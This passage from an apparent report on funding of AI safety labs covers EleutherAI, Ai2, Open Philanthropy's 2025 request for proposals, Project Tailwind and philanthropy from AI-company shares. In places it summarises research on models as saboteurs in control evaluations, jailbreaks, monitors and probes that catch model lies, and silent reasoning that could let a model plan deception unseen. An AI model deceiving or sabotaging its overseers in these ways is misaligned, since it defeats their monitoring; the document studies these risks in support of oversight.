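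Someone who had watched KataGo defeat professionals would have had no reason to suspect this. They could infer almost nothing from its very good average performance about its worst case, which is what matters when someone is trying to make a system fail. Redwood had learned something similar when it tried to stop a language model from describing injuries. Go is a cleaner test because the rules determine who won, while Redwood's test required someone to judge whether a story was violent. It is less clear how far the result applies to language models, which don't play against a single opponent under fixed rules.

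### EleutherAI: from volunteers to a nonprofit

EleutherAI began in 2020 on the chat service Discord, where volunteers set out to build an open counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3. They had almost no money, and technology companies lent them the computers. By 2022 they had released a 20-billion-parameter language model that anyone could download. In 2023 the group became a nonprofit with paid staff. Its first backers included the AI companies Stability AI and Hugging Face, the design company Canva, the computing company Lambda, and Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub.

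EleutherAI had a view about safety from early on, though it differed somewhat from MIRI's. It considers AI both very promising and potentially dangerous, and objects to leaving decisions about it to the employees of a handful of companies. Independent researchers can study a powerful model only if someone gives them access, so EleutherAI treats building open models as part of the work on alignment and interpretability. MIRI, by contrast, had kept its research private by default.

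One of the most useful products of this approach is Pythia, the family of models that Timaeus compressed to test its estimates of complexity. Pythia has 16 models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and EleutherAI published saved copies of each from 154 points in training. Anyone can compare these copies to study when a network learned something. A theory group with a few hundred thousand dollars could not have paid to produce them itself.

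In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave EleutherAI $2,642,273 over four years to support interpretability research by Nora Belrose and assistants she would hire. That is about $661,000 a year, enough for two and a half researchers at the imaginary lab's rate. The money should run out in 2027. Like a university professor's grant, it is tied more to one person than to a particular result. Belrose can change direction without asking for new money, but EleutherAI can't use the grant to pay the people who train its models.

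Belrose's group has worked extensively on sparse autoencoders, networks used to find the directions in which a model stores its features. A large model can yield millions of these directions, too many for people to examine. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, by Gonçalo Paulo, Belrose and colleagues (2024), describes a way to automate the work. One language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description of it. Another model is given only the description and predicts whether the feature will be active in other passages. If it predicts badly, the description was probably wrong or too vague. The group published its code, so other labs can use the method.

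A less welcome result came later, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and text, changing only the random numbers they started from. On one layer of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, autoencoders with about 131,000 features each had only 30 per cent of them in common.

If there were one correct list of features and the method found it, two runs should agree. Paulo and Belrose concluded that such a list is better seen as one useful way to divide up the model's activity than as a complete inventory of what the model uses. An older type of sparse autoencoder gave more stable results, so the problem may lie partly in the tool's design. Still, anyone who argues that a network has no machinery for deception because the list has no such feature must explain why a second list wouldn't have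 contained one. The experiment was fairly cheap, and it speaks well of the researchers that they tested and cast doubt on a method their own group had invested in.

The Open Philanthropy grant is too small to support a lab that trains large models, so EleutherAI has to find the rest of its money elsewhere. Companies can give computing time more easily than the cash it needs for salaries, and the founding donors included start-ups whose finances could change quickly. But the grant covers four years, a long time for this field, and it may have mattered more to Belrose's group than its size suggests.

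### Ai2: a large budget and small reserves

Ai2's money came first from Allen's company, Vulcan, and after his death from his estate, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers*. Allen did not leave the institute an endowment, though people often speak as if he had. Its tax returns, collected in ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence*, show that it kept little in reserve. The runway again counts all net assets.

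| Year | Income ($ million) | Spending ($ million) | Net assets at year end ($ million) | Runway (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 53.0 | 43.6 | 10.2 | 3 |
| 2022 | 103.2 | 97.3 | 15.9 | 2 |
| 2023 | 110.9 | 110.9 | 18.1 | 2 |
| 2024 | 205.8 | 145.4 | 81.5 | 7 |

Ai2 spent 22 times as much as MIRI in 2024, but MIRI could have lasted four times as long without another gift. At the end of 2023, Ai2 had enough money to operate for about two months. Its managers could accept that because they had a donor who was expected to pay every year. The arrangement works well as long as the donor and the institute want the same things.

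Gifts and grants made up at least 99 per cent of Ai2's income in each of these years. Since 2023 it has filed the tax form for private foundations, a category that generally covers charities without broad public support. Ai2 pays more like a company than a small charity. Ali Farhadi, then chief executive, received about $2.1 million in 2024, and several research directors received between $750,000 and $1 million. Even so, salaries were only about 57 per cent of spending in 2022, compared with three-quarters at MIRI.

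Other donors mostly pay for particular projects. The Gates Foundation gave Ai2 $1.76 million over two years for a test of AI systems that teach mathematics (*Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024), and had given $751,000 the year before to improve public understanding of AI. Together, the two grants are less than Ai2 spent in an average week in 2024. Bishop (2026), in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*, reports that Google gave about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits to turn one of its weather models into an open tool for projecting the climate up to 50 years ahead.

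### The award from Nvidia and the National Science Foundation

The largest outside contribution came in 2025, when the US National Science Foundation (NSF) committed $75 million and the chip company Nvidia $77 million to an Ai2-led project to build open AI models for scientists. GeekWire's *Allen Institute for AI lands $152M from Nvidia and NSF* reports that the award runs for five years, that Nvidia is supplying hardware and software, and that most of the funding is for computing. The award averages $30.4 million a year, about a fifth of what Ai2 spent in 2024, and four universities share in it. It therefore gives Ai2 powerful computers but little money for staff.

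The NSF presented the project as a way to keep the United States ahead in AI and to help scientists whose universities can no longer afford to build such models. Nvidia had its own reason to contribute, since it sells the chips that anyone training or running an open model is likely to need.

Ai2's main model families are OLMo, for text, and Molmo, which also handles images. Ai2 releases the training data, code and testing tools along with the weights, so that others can repeat the work. Many companies publish only the weights and still call the model open. Ai2's approach also allows experiments that are impossible on a closed model. For example, Yuan He, then at Oxford, counted names in OLMo's training data to study how their frequency leads a model to treat equivalent facts differently.

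The new computers were running by May 2026. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that exploratory work can take up 82 per cent of a training effort. For a $10 million model, that is $8.2 million for experiments that a company would normally keep private and its competitors would have to repeat. Ai2 argues that publishing them makes each dollar go further. It also reports that a version of Molmo with 8 billion parameters now beats the original with 72 billion on important tests. These are Ai2's own figures, but outsiders can check the Molmo result by downloading both models.

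### A change of terms in 2026

In March 2026 Farhadi announced he was leaving. Bill Hilf, who chairs the board, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to work on the largest models, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing, and that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". The board had to ask whether trying to keep up was the best use of charitable money. Microsoft soon hired Farhadi, along with Ai2's chief operating officer, Sophie Lebrecht, and two senior researchers, including Hanna Hajishirzi, who had helped lead both OLMo and the NSF project.

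Money also seems to have played a part. Ai2's main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up under Allen's instructions. People with knowledge of the situation told GeekWire that the fund was replacing its overall annual support with funding based on proposals from Ai2, and would probably favor practical uses of AI over open general-purpose models. A spokesperson for the fund replied that Ai2's mission had not changed and that the fund was still developing its strategy.

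The fund's other giving fits the anonymous account. It also supports an Allen Institute programme, described in *New AI BioDesign accelerator combines experimental biology and artificial intelligence*, in which researchers at a separate bioscience institute and its partners will build open AI models for designing biological systems.

Ai2 is in effect moving from general support to project grants. It had funding for all its 2026 plans, so no programme had to close when the researchers left. But a scientist who expects to spend three years on a model will also consider next year's funding, and Microsoft could offer far more computing than Ai2 ever had.

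Peter Clark, who became interim chief executive, said in May that open models remained fundamental to Ai2. He listed four priorities: understanding how AI systems behave and making them more reliable, tools for scientists, robotics, and environmental work. Ai2's announcements between August and November seem to mix old and new. It released software for training large open models, but also satellite data, a robotics simulator and a tool for writing scientific reports, and it expanded a partnership with a cancer institute.

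### What a lab outside EA funding chose

Ai2 does not depend on EA donors, and it has not studied toy models or alignment theory. Clark's first priority overlaps with interpretability, but Ai2 pursues it mainly by building large models and letting other people examine them. This lends some support to the suspicion that EA money explains why so many small labs study superposition or ideal reasoners.

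FAR.AI depends on Coefficient Giving for most of its promised funding, yet its best-known work is an attack on a complete, working system. EleutherAI was building language models before Open Philanthropy funded its interpretability group, and it kept building them afterwards. So EA donors don't always pay for theory, and a lab that accepts their money doesn't have to drop its other interests.

Ai2 also differs from the other labs in too many ways to isolate the effect of its donors. It spent 17 times as much as FAR.AI in 2024. A group with six researchers may choose toy models because it can't afford anything larger, whoever its donors are, but Ai2 never had that constraint. The founders' goals differed too. Allen wanted an institute that would advance AI and put it to use, and he hired people who wanted the same, while Yudkowsky wanted to prevent a catastrophe. Each then found donors who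 agreed with him, or already was close to one. If you only look at the labs afterwards, you can't tell whether the donors changed the research or picked researchers they liked.

A better comparison would be between two small labs of about the same age, with similar staff and computers but different donors. Such a pair is hard to find, partly because few donors outside the EA network have supported small alignment groups for long.

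Following one lab while its funding changes may be more informative. This is now possible at Ai2, where the main donor is changing its terms but the mission and most of the staff are the same. The evidence there is still mixed, because Farhadi might have left for a company with more computers under any funding arrangement. The fund's decisions on Ai2's first proposals should be better evidence, especially if the fund rejects a request for money to build another general-purpose OLMo model.

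## Open Philanthropy's 2025 request for proposals: a donor lists research topics

Ai2's main donor now wants to see proposals before it pays. Open Philanthropy went further in early 2025 and published a list of 21 topics it wanted people to study, with notes on what a good proposal for each would contain. Before then, it had mostly approached grantees itself, so outsiders could learn its preferences mainly from past grants.

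In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough. Most grants would be between $50,000 and $5 million, so $40 million would cover 8 grants at the top of that range or 800 at the bottom.

Applicants started with a 300-word outline. Open Philanthropy expected to answer within two weeks, so people whose ideas didn't suit it would find out before writing a full proposal. It recommended that anyone it invited to continue send a full proposal within six weeks, and it aimed to decide about two months after that. With another three weeks for payment, an applicant could wait four and a half months from outline to money, which is no faster than one of the funder's ordinary investigations. Applicants didn't need an introduction, and graduate students could apply.

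Grants could pay for computing, a project of six months to two years, a new professor's lab or a new organisation. Existing nonprofit labs could also ask for general support, which they could in principle use to pay their core teams, even though the funder had chosen the research topics.

### Stars and daggers

Open Philanthropy marked its eight favourite research areas with a star, and three areas where it would be hard to persuade with a dagger. It advised applicants to avoid those three areas if they had a choice.

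| Group | Areas | Starred | Daggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking AI systems and defending them | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour in language models | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Model transparency, including interpretability | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Predicting behaviour from theory | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Other approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Six of the eight starred areas are about provoking, catching or preventing misbehaviour in language models. One is control evaluations, in which one team treats a model as a saboteur and chooses how it will attack, while another team tries to get useful work out of it without letting the sabotage succeed. Another is jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to break its developer's rules. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the detailed guide, asked for "competent" violations, where a model pursues a forbidden goal effectively, perhaps over many steps. The funder didn't want studies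 of models that only misunderstood a request, because it expected those mistakes to become rarer as models improved.

The three topics marked with daggers were new network designs that would be easier to understand, conceptual work on AI risk, and new approaches to aligning superintelligence. The conceptual work included research on the nature of agency, close to what MIRI used to do. Open Philanthropy thought such work had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability" and admitted that it might not have the expertise to recognise a good proposal. It had had the same trouble judging MIRI's papers in 2016. It was prepared to pay for an initial three or six months of planning for the new alignment approaches.

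The daggers were a poor guide to what the funder would support later, since its grant to Resolution pays for teams in agent foundations and philosophy. The funder may have changed its mind about these subjects, or it may have kept its doubts but trusted Irving to choose the right people. A funder has much less information for judging a stranger who sends a 300-word outline.

### What the interpretability entries asked for

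Model transparency was the largest group on the list, with seven areas. The guide's conditions were mostly meant to stop researchers from producing explanations that nobody could use or check.

| Area | What applicants should do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Applications of white-box techniques (starred) | Use a model's internal workings for a practical task | Compare the result with the best methods that use only inputs and outputs |
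| Activation monitoring | Detect bad behaviour from a model's internal activity as it runs | Compare the detector with strong alternatives |
| Finding feature representations | Look for features in ways that avoid the basic problems of sparse autoencoders | Name the problem that the project addresses |
| Toy models | Explain something puzzling in large models, or take apart a small network completely | Name the puzzle, or choose a network that will teach something new |
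| Externalising reasoning | Train small models that do most of their reasoning in writing | Go further than companies already have reason to |
| Benchmarks | Build standard tests for interpretability methods | None, though realistic networks were preferable |
| More transparent architectures (daggered) | Design networks that are easier to understand | Eventually build a language model as capable as the smallest Pythia |

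White-box methods use a model's internals, while black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs. The starred entry required a comparison between the two because white-box methods had a disappointing record. Open Philanthropy cited an attempt to reduce a model's bias by adjusting features from a sparse autoencoder, which had worked no better than rewording the prompt. It also cited work by Wu and Hilton on estimating the probability of rare outputs, in which a black-box sampling method had beaten the white-box one. Open Philanthropy expected existing methods to fall short of many of the practical goals it listed, and was willing to fund research into why they failed.

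A method can do worse in such a comparison and still be useful. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's answers catches 80 per cent of its lies, and a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, catches 60 per cent. If the probe catches 60 per cent of the lies the monitor misses, together they catch 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 92 per cent. If it catches only lies that the monitor also catches, the total stays at 80 per cent. The guide therefore allowed for probes that were worse than the alternative on their own but improved results when combined with it.

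In its entry on features, Open Philanthropy came closest to telling researchers in a busy area to change direction. It considered sparse autoencoders a significant breakthrough but listed several faults, including errors that seemed to persist. Because many people were already adjusting the design, it preferred proposals that differed more substantially, and it warned against small changes made to improve a standard score.

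One question was whether a model always stores a feature as a direction, as most methods assume. A model might store the days of the week as points on a circle, for example, and a tool that looks for separate directions could miss the pattern. Another question was whether features are always sparse. A sparse autoencoder is built to find features that are rarely active, so it may split a common feature into many narrower ones. Researchers could also try to break down a network's weights directly, without first listing the features in its activity.

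### Toy models

The guide marked toy models with neither a star nor a dagger. It gave *Toy Models of Superposition* as an example of their use and also cited the capacity paper by Scherlis and colleagues at Redwood. Open Philanthropy asked for two kinds of project.

In the first, a researcher would build a toy model to explain something that people had seen in large language models but did not understand. One example is feature splitting, in which a small sparse autoencoder might find a single feature for dogs while a larger one finds a separate feature for each breed. Open Philanthropy wanted to know which properties of the data cause this, and whether categories and subcategories in the data affect how a network arranges its features. Superposition experiments usually use independent features, so this work would have addressed one of their main simplifications.

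Open Philanthropy also asked whether a language model that picks up a task from examples in its prompt is really learning. The model may just be recognising a task from its training, like the transformers that memorised a list of rules in Timaeus's experiment. Open Philanthropy also suggested studying how training, which improves a network in small steps, can produce mechanisms with several parts that are useful only together.

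The second kind of project would explain everything that a small network does. The guide's example to follow was Neel Nanda and colleagues' complete explanation of one such network. That network had since become a standard test case for new tools, and Open Philanthropy thought it reasonable to worry that methods would end up suited only to it and closely related networks. The funder wanted a wider range of examples, such as networks that carry out logical operations or update probabilities as they read a sequence.

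The last of these is easy to illustrate with two coins, one fair and the other landing heads 90 per cent of the time. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it twice, getting two heads. The probability that it is the biased coin is now

0.9² / (0.9² + 0.5²) = 0.81 / 1.06 = 76 per cent

The chance of a third head is therefore 0.76 × 0.9 + 0.24 × 0.5, or about 81 per cent. If the next toss is a tail instead, the probability that the coin is biased falls to 39 per cent. A network that predicts the tosses as well as possible has to track this probability in some form. According to the guide, Shai and colleagues had found that small models do store such probabilities, and that a simple weighted sum can recover them, but had not explained how the models calculate them, which an applicant could have tried to do.

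Open Philanthropy required every project to study language models or offer insights that could plausibly transfer to them. Researchers studying toy models could leave work with an actual language model for later, though Open Philanthropy listed it as desirable. The requirements were stricter for theorists who wanted to explain what networks tend to learn. They had to avoid relying on unrealistic assumptions and check that real networks did not commonly violate their claims. Open Philanthropy preferred experiments to mathematics wherever an experiment could answer the question.

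Being lenient at the start makes sense, because researchers may not know what to look for in a large model until they have finished with the toy one. But Bhagat and colleagues later found that a celebrated toy network had been learning noise, so a plausible link to large models is weak protection against a misleading toy model. A wider collection of toy models helps more, since a method that works on ten different networks is less likely to depend on the quirks of one, though not if all ten leave out the same feature of large models.

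### Did the call lead or follow?

Open Philanthropy wrote that it had consulted unnamed technical advisers and that the list favoured subjects its grant evaluators knew. It didn't claim to have found the most important questions in the field. It expected to fund some work outside the 21 areas, but gave priority to applications that fitted them.

Nearly every entry in the guide builds on published research, much of it from labs that depend on the same donors. The entry on control evaluations builds on work by Greenblatt at Redwood, and the one on rare misbehaviour on the Alignment Research Center's programme. The guide lists singular learning theory among the idealised theories that researchers could compare with real training, and Kosoy had pointed out the gap between the two in Timaeus's work. The toy-model papers it cites include one by Bushnaq and Mendel, presumably the Jake Mendel who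 now recommends grants at Coefficient Giving.

So the call's choice of subjects mostly followed the field, or at least the part of it that Open Philanthropy knew. This process can be circular. Redwood developed control evaluations with general support from Open Philanthropy, which then starred the subject and gave Redwood a grant under the call. The star could still be reasonable, because a funder that has watched a line of research for years should know more about it than about others. But someone with an equally good idea that the evaluators had never worked on would have started at a disadvantage.

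The call did more to guide researchers on standards of evidence. For rare misbehaviour, for example, Open Philanthropy preferred test cases where researchers could also find the right answer by brute force. If an event happens once in 100,000 runs, 10 million runs will produce about 100 examples, enough to estimate its frequency to within roughly 10 per cent. Researchers could then check a quicker method against that figure before relying on it for events too rare to count. Publishing a preference like this can affect people who never receive a grant, because anyone hoping for one has a reason to include the check.

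It is harder to show that the call changed what people studied. Stochastic parameter decomposition, a method for splitting up weights, came out later in 2025 and would have fitted the entry on features. But the guide already cited an earlier attempt by Braun and colleagues, so the idea was not new. A fair test would track what applicants studied before and after the call, including those Open Philanthropy turned down.

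### The grants

Redwood's $1.1 million would have been less than 3 per cent of the planned $40 million. Granted AI, a website that lists funding opportunities, describes two other subjects that received money. One is how AI agents that operate a computer by themselves tend to do things their users did not intend. This fits the starred entry on jailbreaks and accidental misbehaviour.

The other project is about why transformers fail at multi-hop reasoning, which means combining facts that the model knows separately. To name the mother of *Frankenstein*'s author, a model has to get from the book to Mary Shelley and from her to Mary Wollstonecraft. In the guide, Open Philanthropy wrote that models could do this reliably only if they wrote out the intermediate steps. It suggested that a model might need to do this kind of reasoning silently to plan a deception without leaving a written trace.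 A limit on silent reasoning would therefore help people who monitor what models write. Researchers had already used toy models to study the problem.

These grants are too few to show how Open Philanthropy divided the money between areas, or between universities, nonprofits and individuals. It is also unclear how many people applied. *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* (2025), which announced the call, described it as partly an experiment to find out how many researchers wanted such funding. A British programme suggests that the number was large. UK AISI, the government's AI Security Institute, received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in the first round of its Alignment Project. It invited 101 full proposals and announced 60 grants, so at most 7.5 per cent of applications succeeded.

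Coefficient Giving reports committing $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and building up the field, about nine times the $40 million offered in Open Philanthropy's request for proposals. Even if Open Philanthropy spent the full $40 million that year, most of the money must have reached grantees in other ways.

### Project Tailwind

By September 2026 Coefficient Giving was looking for people to start organisations. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three stages of funding under a new call, Project Tailwind. The last column of the table uses the imaginary lab's cost of $260,000 per researcher per year and pairs the smallest grant at each stage with the shortest period and the largest with the longest.

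| Stage | Grant | Period | Researchers it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed, to develop an idea | $200,000 to $2 million | 9 to 18 months | 1 to 5 |
| Seed, to build an organisation | $2 million to $20 million | 18 to 36 months | 5 to 26 |
| Scale, for exceptional teams | $20 million to more than $200 million | Not fixed | Depends on the plan |

The smallest grant is larger than Timaeus's initial budget. Founders don't need a legal entity for the first stage, and they can ask for the next stage after three months if the work is going well. Coefficient Giving encourages them to pay themselves and their staff competitive salaries. It can also fund companies whose legal form commits them to a public benefit, though it says nonprofits are simpler.

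Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* asks for "philanthropic founders", people who care more about solving a large problem than about making a large profit. They must explain how their organisation would directly reduce the risk of a catastrophe from AI. Useful backgrounds include machine learning research, auditing, building secure systems and running a company. Anyone can apply, but personal contacts will still matter because Coefficient Giving is also recruiting talent scouts and paying a bounty for successful referrals of founders.

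Coefficient Giving's *Build something important* also lists ideas, each of which a grantmaker wants to fund. Applicants may propose something else, and the funder expects the best founders to have strong views. In 2025 it set conditions for individual experiments, but now it mostly has to judge whether a person can hire a team and choose good work for it, which gives the founder more control over the research.

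Strong candidates can go straight to a short meeting and get a decision soon afterwards. Coefficient Giving has simplified its approvals, and a typical grant now needs the agreement of only one person besides the main investigator. It approved its grant for Tsimerman's mathematics institute 12 days after they first spoke. Most applicants will not get this treatment. In the 2025 call, the funder promised everyone an early answer, but Tailwind's staff do not expect to reply to every submission, and they automatically discard any that their software identifies as written by AI.

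The funder's limited staff time explains much of this. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, and says it could do more if it had more people to investigate grants. One $20 million grant takes far less staff time than 400 grants of $50,000. So a founder with a large plan suits the funder well at the moment, while a researcher who needs one year's salary to study a toy model may do better with a regrantor.

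## Donations that come from AI company shares

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, eight times the three-year grant it gave MIRI later that year. OpenAI was then a nonprofit funded by donations. It received about $137 million in its first four years, roughly a third of it from Elon Musk, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race*. The donors got no shares in return. Today the largest new donations that safety labs can hope for would come from people and foundations that own shares in OpenAI or in Anthropic, the company that several of OpenAI's early staff left to start. Funding for labs that examine these two companies could therefore come to depend on the companies' value.

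### The 2017 grant and the board seat

Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $10 million a year for three years as general support. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains that its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for more alignment research and more analysis of future policy problems. OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed this partnership instead and expected to achieve more through it than through the money.

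Open Philanthropy reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It knew of only two organisations outside universities and governments, OpenAI and DeepMind, that clearly did leading research aimed at building such AI. It was also comfortable with the size of the grant because OpenAI had other large sources of money. It was often reluctant to supply too much of a grantee's income, though four years later it was providing almost all of Redwood's funding.

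Open Philanthropy disclosed considerable conflicts of interest. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, where Dario is chief executive and Daniela is president. Open Philanthropy also wrote that it had singled out OpenAI and DeepMind based largely on its technical advisers' views, so at least two of those advisers may have been assessing their own employer.

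In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, OpenAI must have wanted the endorsement of a funder known for taking AI risk seriously. The money seems to have mattered, since the $30 million grant was more than a fifth of the $137 million in donations, but OpenAI may also have wanted the endorsement.

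The board seat's effect is unclear. In the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, one participant recalled that Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, had offered the seat as a friendly invitation, not in exchange for the grant. The discussion also includes a warning that it is hard to show what difference a single director made. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask after three years whether its involvement was tangibly helping OpenAI reduce risks, but outsiders still have little evidence to judge this.

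### How OpenAI's charity became a shareholder

Training large models soon cost more than donors were giving. In 2019 OpenAI created a commercial subsidiary that could take money from investors. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware approved a further restructuring, which left the original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with 26 per cent of the business. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* puts the foundation's value at $130 billion. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) puts the value of the stake at about $220 billion by May 2026.

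Most of this wealth is in shares. To give away large amounts, the foundation has to sell some of them, so its budget depends on what investors will pay for OpenAI. Its early grants were small compared with its wealth. One round of $40.5 million went to nonprofits working on civic engagement and workforce development. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation in California, called the initial grants "embarrassingly small" for an organisation with OpenAI's resources.

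The foundation has promised to give away $1 billion by the end of 2026, less than half a per cent of the stake's value in May. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, suspects it will eventually become a private foundation, which would normally have to pay out 5 per cent of its assets each year. On $220 billion that would be $11 billion, about eleven times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. But the money would also have to cover the foundation's other causes, such as treating disease. The foundation's closest area to AI safety is "AI resilience", which Berger says Coefficient Giving has funded heavily.

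The foundation is meant to hold the company to its mission, but most of its directors also sit on the company's board (Inside Philanthropy, 2026). A safety lab that applied for a grant would therefore be asking for money from people who oversee the company it might want to criticise. By the middle of 2026, the foundation had not named an executive director.

OpenAI itself has also funded outside researchers through a grant. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it announced $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million, for the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. That is about a fifth of the project's fund, which came to more than £27 million and also includes money from other public bodies, companies and charities. Projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million, so OpenAI's grant could pay for anything from about six large projects to just over a hundred small ones.

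Much of the work the fund supports is theoretical, in subjects such as computational complexity, game theory and cryptography. OpenAI says it wants people outside the company to try ideas that may not fit any one organisation's plans, in case today's main methods stop working as models improve. It also says its grant doesn't affect which projects the fund selects, and only lets the fund support more of those that experts have already reviewed. This is much safer than a direct grant from OpenAI to a lab. OpenAI could still influence the size of a later round by giving more or less, but researchers would find it hard to tailor their applications to please a donor that never reads them.

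### Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic

Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, took part in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. His wife, Cari Tuna, told Forbes India that it was not obvious then that such companies would make money. In early 2025 the couple moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle so that any large profit would go to charity, and to avoid suspicion of a conflict of interest. In November 2025, Forbes India estimated the stake's value at $500 million. Neither the couple nor their foundation owns part of OpenAI, because the $30 million it received from them was a gift.

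The transfer means the couple can't get richer from those shares, but their charitable giving still benefits if Anthropic does well. The effect is probably modest for now. In late 2025, Moskovitz had another $11 billion of his own and Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, had about $10 billion, so the Anthropic stake was only about 2 per cent of the total. The stake has presumably grown a good deal since, and if it had risen to $3 billion with nothing else changed, it would now be about an eighth. Some of the remaining fortune may also depend on AI, since Moskovitz made his money at Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, develops AI models.

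### Pledges and actual gifts

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders had already pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth (Fortune, 2026). At the listing price, their pledge is worth $112 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. This implies they together own about $140 billion in shares, an average of $20 billion each. The pledges are apparently not legally binding.

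The company also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund and matches employees' gifts of shares with more shares. In *akrolsmir's Shortform*, Austin Chen of Manifund noted that Anthropic's careers page offered to match gifts one for one, up to a quarter of an employee's share grant. He remembered the earlier offer as three for one. If so, a $1 million gift from an employee granted $4 million in shares would send $2 million to charity under the newer terms, compared with $4 million under the earlier ones.

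| Source | What it holds or has promised | Approximate value | What it has given or planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI | $220 billion (May 2026) | A $40.5 million round; $1 billion promised by the end of 2026 |
| Anthropic's co-founders | 80% of their shares | $112 billion | At least one gift planned, to a children's savings programme |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of Anthropic | $75 billion | The fund is new |
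| Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic stake | Shares already in a nonprofit | $500 million (November 2025) | Total unclear |

The three largest rows add up to $407 billion, but the known gifts are tiny by comparison and mostly unrelated to safety research. After Anthropic's listing, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said at least one co-founder would donate within weeks to Trump Accounts, the children's savings programme. Anthropic itself has also given money, including $10,000 to each of at least 400 nonprofits hosting people it pays to help them use Claude. Those grants total at least $4 million, not counting the cost of the staff, and have the side effect of introducing the nonprofits to Anthropic's product.

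Employees may have given more than the table shows, because many put their donations in donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity that holds the money until the donor recommends where it should go. Donors get the tax benefit immediately but have no deadline for passing the money on. In Asterisk magazine's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich calls these funds a scandal, because the companies that run them earn fees for as long as the money stays there. Berger is less worried because he believes the funds pay out around 20 per cent a year on average. Reich objects that an average can hide accounts that pay nothing for decades.

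According to Observer, the foundation of Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and his wife Lori reported $126 million in grants in 2024, but about $82 million of that went into a donor-advised fund, whose public filings don't show where the money goes next. The foundation's total may therefore include money that hasn't yet reached a working charity.

Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so a large increase in their donations to safety labs is unlikely before then.

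### The $40 billion projection

In the interview *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Berger said that AI wealth could add "$40-ish billion" a year to American giving. The figure builds on an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. It assumes that Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares, which would create roughly $370 billion to $400 billion in charitable assets, and that the owners spend 10 per cent of those assets each year. Berger compared the result to four or five Gates Foundations. An extra $40 billion would add less than a tenth to total US giving of around $600 billion a year.

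Anthropic has now met its part of the first condition, but the 10 per cent is much less certain. Reich says that even during earlier waves of large donations, wealthy people gave away only 1 to 1.5 per cent a year. The table shows how much different rates of giving would produce from $400 billion, and how much would be left if the shares lost 80 per cent of their value.

| Share of assets spent each year | Giving at today's prices | Giving after an 80% fall |
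|---|---|---|
| 1.5%, the top of Reich's range | $6 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 5%, the usual minimum for private foundations | $20 billion | $4 billion |
| 10%, as in the projection | $40 billion | $8 billion |

Donations could be higher, because people who think AI will soon change everything have good reason to spend quickly. Reich notes that they might give away far more than 10 per cent a year if they act on that belief. Berger gives a single figure but thinks the range of possible outcomes is wide, because they depend on the value of two volatile companies.

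Only part of the money would go to AI safety. Some donors prefer global health or animal welfare, and roughly half of the assets belong to the OpenAI Foundation. But safety research is a small field, so even a small share would greatly increase its funding. In Manifund's 2025 conference talk *How to spend 100x more on safety*, Chen estimated that the world spent 100 to 1,000 times as much on AI as on making it safe. A twentieth of the projected $40 billion would add $2 billion a year to safety funding, about twice what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to the field in 2026.

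### A lab whose donor holds AI shares

Consider again the imaginary lab with six researchers, which spends $1,560,000 a year and has $1,040,000 in the bank. Suppose that it has a single donor, who has $15.6 million and gives away 10 per cent of it each year, exactly enough to cover the lab's costs. If a fraction s of the donor's wealth is in AI shares and the shares fall by a fraction d, the part of the wealth that remains is

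1 − s × d

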